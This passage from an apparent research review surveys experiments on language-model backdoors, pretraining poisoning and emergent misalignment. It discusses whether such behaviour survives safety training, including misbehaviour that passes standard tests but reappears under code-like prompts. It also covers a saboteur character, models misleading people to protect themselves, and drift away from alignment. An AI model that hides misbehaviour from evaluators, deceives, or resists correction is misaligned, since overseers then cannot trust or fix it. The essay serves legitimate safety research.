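The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model and came from 37 million tokens of training, while the others came from more than 100 million. Scratchpad data made backdoors weaker, whereas the original paper found that it made them stronger. The result on size doesn't directly contradict the original paper, which compared sizes only under reinforcement learning. Still, nobody could have predicted the results in this table from the 2024 findings. The replicators also easily removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had built.

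Pirate training did not fully remove the backdoor, which came back when the replicators trained a pirate model to talk normally again. The likely explanation is that the model had learned to talk like a pirate in reply to everything, including prompts with the trigger, and this overrode the old response without erasing it. An extinguished response in an animal also returns when the animal leaves the place where it learned to stop responding.

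Some backdoors faded early in the removal training and then returned while the same training continued. Palit and colleagues saw a similar collapse and return in invented biographical facts, but the replicators don't know whether the cause is the same. The strength of the training also mattered. Pirate training stopped the backdoor behaviour in the 70B models in under 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate. A claim that a behaviour "survives safety training" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how strong the training was.

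### Behaviours planted in pretraining

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested behaviours introduced during pre-training. They trained models with 0.6 to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of which came from planted conversations scattered at random. The models then went through ordinary post-training with supervised examples and preference pairs, including safety data.

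Three of the four planted behaviours depended on a trigger: writing gibberish, repeating the user's prompt word for word, and helping with harmful requests. The fourth, holding false or biased beliefs such as that California is larger than Texas, needed no trigger. Gibberish, repetition and the planted beliefs all survived post-training, gibberish even when the planted text was only 0.001% of the total. Harmful compliance did not survive, since poisoned models given the trigger were no less safe than clean ones.

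Part of the explanation is probably that safety training deals with harmful requests and has nothing to do with gibberish or the size of California. But that doesn't explain why repetition survived. The planted examples of repetition used instructions from OpenAssistant, a public collection, and post-training used the same collection with normal replies. So post-training also included normal replies to this kind of instruction, at least without the trigger.

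Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that their models were too weak to learn a pattern as complicated as a coherent answer to a harmful request. Repeating a prompt or producing random characters is much simpler. The trigger still disrupted the models' replies to harmful requests, often turning them into nonsense, which a safety classifier doesn't count as harmful. The team also reported only examples from before post-training, not success rates, so there may never have been a working jailbreak for the safety training to remove.

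Neither experiment supports treating a behaviour's persistence as a sign that it arose early. In one, a behaviour that arose late survived the training meant to remove it, and in the other, a behaviour that arose early apparently did not.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Broad misbehaviour can arise without anyone deliberately training it in. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers containing security holes that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice, in the original case of emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report that 20% of the original model's answers to a set of test questions were misaligned, rising to 65% when the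 prompts resembled the coding tasks.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice. When the team mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared with a quarter of the examples bad for health advice, but only with three-quarters bad for code.

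Susceptibility varies enormously between models. Domingues and colleagues measured how much of the remaining room for misbehaviour each fine-tuned model used up:

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $r$ is the rate of a given misbehaviour. If a model deceives in half of the tests before fine-tuning, a $\Delta$ of 0.425 means the rate rises to about 71% afterwards. Averaged over 13 datasets and eight kinds of misbehaviour, $\Delta$ ranged from 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 in Ministral 3 14B, with no clear relation to model size. Control models trained on good answers to the same prompts barely changed.

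The two newest models changed least, but this may not reflect better training. The study used LoRA, which in Qwen3.8 left an important part of 48 of the 64 layers untouched, so the method may have been unable to change the model much. The other new model, Gemma 4 31B, scored only 0.079 overall but 0.425 on deception, the behaviour that rose most consistently across models. Insecure code, the original cause of the effect, produced no misaligned answers to the eight original questions in this study, although it did increase discrimination. The study used one fairly gentle training recipe and ran each combination once, so a different recipe might produce a different ranking.

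### The same code, on request

As a control, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class about security. Models trained on this version seemed fine. The example replies were identical, so the code couldn't be the whole cause. The effect apparently also depended on what the code implied about the assistant writing it, since a teacher's helper and a saboteur might produce the same program.

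Dubiński and colleagues found that this control had hidden some of the damage. They retested GPT-4.1 models trained on the requested code, adding wording about preparing class materials to the test questions. The rate of misaligned answers rose from nearly zero to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%.

Developers sometimes use a related method called inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look expected. One test trained GPT-4.1 on data that would normally teach it to take on the persona of Hitler when a question came with a particular formatting instruction. Without inoculation, it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time on such questions. When training included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most copies almost never did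 so. But putting that instruction back after training raised the rate to nearly 100%, and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought back the persona in a substantial share of replies.

A model that had understood the instruction shouldn't respond the same way to its opposite, so this looks much more like a habit triggered by a few familiar words. Results varied a lot between copies of the model, though, and a second inoculation instruction worked better. Training on a model's own replies, or including its written reasoning, also reduced the problem.

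### How much retraining reverses it

Further training can reverse misalignment very quickly. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained on 6,000 insecure programs and trained it on secure code for 35 more steps of four examples each. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code, brought the score down to 0.5%. However, the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so the unrelated training had mostly stopped the misbehaviour from spreading beyond code but had done less to reduce the insecure coding itself.

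Some reports of quick repair are misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, recovery seemed instant because the good financial advice used in training was much longer than the bad advice. The GPT-4o experiment is worth repeating with answers of matched length.

Dubiński and colleagues also looked for misbehaviour that remained after training meant to remove it. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o passed the standard test. When they told it to format its answers as Python strings, 0.41% of the answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the instruction but still very low.

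Mixing the good and bad data hid far more of the misalignment. GPT-4o models trained on one part insecure code to four parts ordinary conversation gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test, but with the Python instruction, 22.3% of their answers were misaligned (31.2% for GPT-4.1). The models apparently learned to behave well in conversation while still learning to behave badly in anything that looked like code. A developer whose data contains a few bad examples is more often in this situation than in the previous one.

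Something similar happened in a more realistic experiment by Anthropic in 2025, described by Dubiński and colleagues. Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks became more broadly misaligned. Safety training on chat removed the misbehaviour in chat, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent.

### Are some lessons easier to learn?

In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling let thirsty rats drink flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a click with every lick. They made some rats ill afterwards and gave others an electric shock. The rats that had been ill then avoided the flavour but not the light and click, while the shocked rats did the reverse. Every rat had experienced all the cues, so which cue a rat learned to avoid depended on the consequence. Many theories of conditioning had assumed that an animal could link any cue to any outcome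 about equally well.

The psychologist Martin Seligman called easily learned associations "prepared" and later suggested that they also resist extinction, which might explain why phobias of snakes are much more common than phobias of electrical sockets. If the same is true of language models, a model should learn most readily whatever fits the structure it already has from pretraining, and what it learns this way should be hardest to remove.

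Emergent misalignment supports the first prediction. Wang and colleagues also produced it by reinforcement learning, where the model sees no examples of bad advice and gets only a score for each attempt. That is very little information from which to build a malicious character, so they suspect that the model already had something suitable. *Follow the Gradient* describes earlier work with a similar argument: a general tendency to misbehave is more stable than a narrow one, fits the training data better, and has more influence on how the model predicts pretraining text. (*Follow the Gradient* (2026) itself looks for traces of the effect in the training signal.)

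Wang and colleagues broke GPT-4o's internal states into about 2.1 million features and looked for those that grew stronger after bad training. The most influential, which they named the "toxic persona", responds in ordinary text mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found related changes in other models, where features for manipulation, sarcasm and role-play grew stronger and those for refusal and empathy grew weaker. But most of the features that changed had no obvious connection with alignment.

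These results fit the persona selection model better than Giordani's proposal that narrow training simply wears away earlier alignment. Wang and colleagues repeated their supervised experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the normal version. This version had no refusal training to wear away, although it had still learned to be a helpful assistant. With reinforcement learning, models without safety training became more misaligned than models with it, so earlier alignment seems to give some protection in that setting.

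Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think that personas explain too little. Using the original model's internal states, they measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the bad training data. The fine-tuned model tended to give worse answers to closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They chose the best layer for each combination, which makes the correlation look somewhat stronger. A model that had fully adopted an evil character should misbehave on distant prompts too, and when they simply told a model to play such a character, its behaviour had no relation to distance.

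They also rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice. Misalignment fell by about half on average when the content was presented as code. Li and colleagues then found the internal direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. The second model got worse, when it should have improved if both had taken on the same persona.

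In both accounts, the model relies on structure that existed before the bad training, but they differ on whether that structure is a character or something less coherent. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* comes closest to testing the general idea. In its synthetic experiments, misalignment spread further from tasks the model had learned well than from those it had learned poorly, though with only six tasks this is suggestive at best. In its natural language experiments, misbehaviour spread more easily to a new topic than from one kind of task to another, such as from giving advice to writing summaries.

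The evidence supports the second prediction much less. Emergent misalignment fits existing structure better than almost anything else researchers have taught a model, yet a few dozen training steps largely reversed it. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, good examples from nearly any topic and task were enough to reverse it. The replicators' sleeper agents had learned an arbitrary link between a tag and a string of abuse, but four of the five kept it through training on ordinary replies, and one of those four also kept it through pirate training.

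Part of the reason may be that general misbehaviour appears in all kinds of conversations, so training on almost any good example helps to remove it. A backdoor has no effect unless its trigger appears, so training without the trigger gives the model no direct reason to change it. The planted beliefs about California may have lasted for the same reason, since few people ask an assistant to compare the areas of states. This explanation is incomplete, because one backdoor in a 70B model mostly disappeared after training that never included its trigger. Still, these cases suggest that the situations a removal method covers could matter more than how naturally the model learned the behaviour.

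Researchers could separate these explanations by copying Garcia and Koelling's design. They would train backdoors with two triggers and two responses, in all four combinations. Some pairs would fit together (an insult and a rude reply) and others wouldn't (an insult and a string of digits). Then they would apply the same removal training to each. If the well-matched pairs lasted longer, that would suggest that prepared learning helps explain why some backdoors persist.

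### Trained characters under pressure

Developers also give assistants a character on purpose, and want it to last. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open method for this. They gave three small models 11 characters, among them a poetic one, a sycophantic one and a saboteur that hides bad advice in helpful-sounding replies. They first trained each model on pairs of replies, to favor the one written in character over the model's usual reply. They then trained it on 12,000 texts it had written, in which it reflected on its character or talked to another copy of itself.

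To test whether the characters were more than an act, the researchers told the models to drop any role-play and answer naturally. A separate classifier then tried to identify the character from the reply. It often could not detect characters set up by an instruction alone, but it usually could detect trained ones. In a second test, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation and the trained model continued it. The classifier's F1 score (maximum 1) was 0.95 for Llama 3.1 8B after the full training and 0.79 for a version trained without the self-written texts. For Qwen2.5 7B, the scores were 0.86 and 0.66.

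So the self-written texts helped, and these averages include the saboteur as well as the kinder characters. But resisting a prompt is a much weaker test than resisting retraining, because a prompt doesn't change the weights. Assistants that refuse nearly every harmful request can refuse far less often after training on harmless instructions. The classifier may also have relied heavily on style, and a model could keep sounding poetic or sarcastic after its values had changed. Maiya and colleagues have released their models, so anyone could fine-tune them on general instructions and see which characters remain.

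### Do aligned models drift?

All of these experiments involve one or two rounds of training. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal consider what might happen over many rounds. Their Alignment Drift Hypothesis is that an aligned AI system will generally become misaligned after enough successive changes, even if developers keep selecting for alignment, as long as the measures they use are fixed and imperfect.

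An aligned system has been compared to a warm pot in a cold room. Being aligned is a very specific state, so random changes to a model's weights or memory are more likely to lead away from it than towards it. Developers can correct the misalignment they detect, but misalignment that their tests miss builds up. Correction can also make the tests less reliable. Training a model until a lie detector stops firing may teach it to lie less, or may just change the internal states that the detector reads.

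The same argument seems to work in reverse, as they acknowledge. Hidden misalignment is also a specific state, because the model has to be misaligned and still pass every test. Drift would favour it only if there were many more ways to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned, and nobody has measured this. Current models don't obviously drift either. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no training in honesty or harmlessness, but its written reasoning looks mostly benign. Most of the misalignment they have seen resembles either characters from pretraining or behaviour that training directly rewarded.

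Drift could also be too slow to matter. In a simulation of 10,000 agents, Clymer and colleagues gave each agent its own probabilities of becoming misaligned and of being caught. Alignment declined with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so it fell about as much between rounds 100 and 1,000 as between rounds 10 and 100. Removing the agents that get caught tends to remove the ones that drift fastest, which leaves a steadier population. When fewer agents were steady at the start, much more misalignment built up before the decline slowed. In a second simulation, based on gradient descent, the detector's estimates of the model's alignment gradually became too high, but this stopped if weakening the detector also carried a penalty.

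A reader who replied to the post thought that damaged fine-tuning would make a model behave more like its base model, with some incoherent bad behaviour but no new goals. On this view, a model that becomes misaligned because developers reward it only for finishing tasks has learned what they taught it rather than drifted.

The best support for the hypothesis in the experiments above is that imperfect tests do miss misbehaviour. Models trained partly on insecure code passed the standard questions but failed when a prompt looked like code. However, that misbehaviour came from bad examples, whereas under the hypothesis it would arise from changes unrelated to alignment. Clymer and colleagues ran a small test of whether models drift when nobody is selecting for alignment, using dilemmas in which a model could mislead people to protect itself. A 70B Llama model barely changed. In GPT-4o mini,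 misalignment rose and then fell, which steady drift wouldn't produce, and the researchers couldn't explain why the two models differed. They concluded that the hypothesis would probably prove wrong or harmless in practice, though it might describe more capable systems better than current ones.
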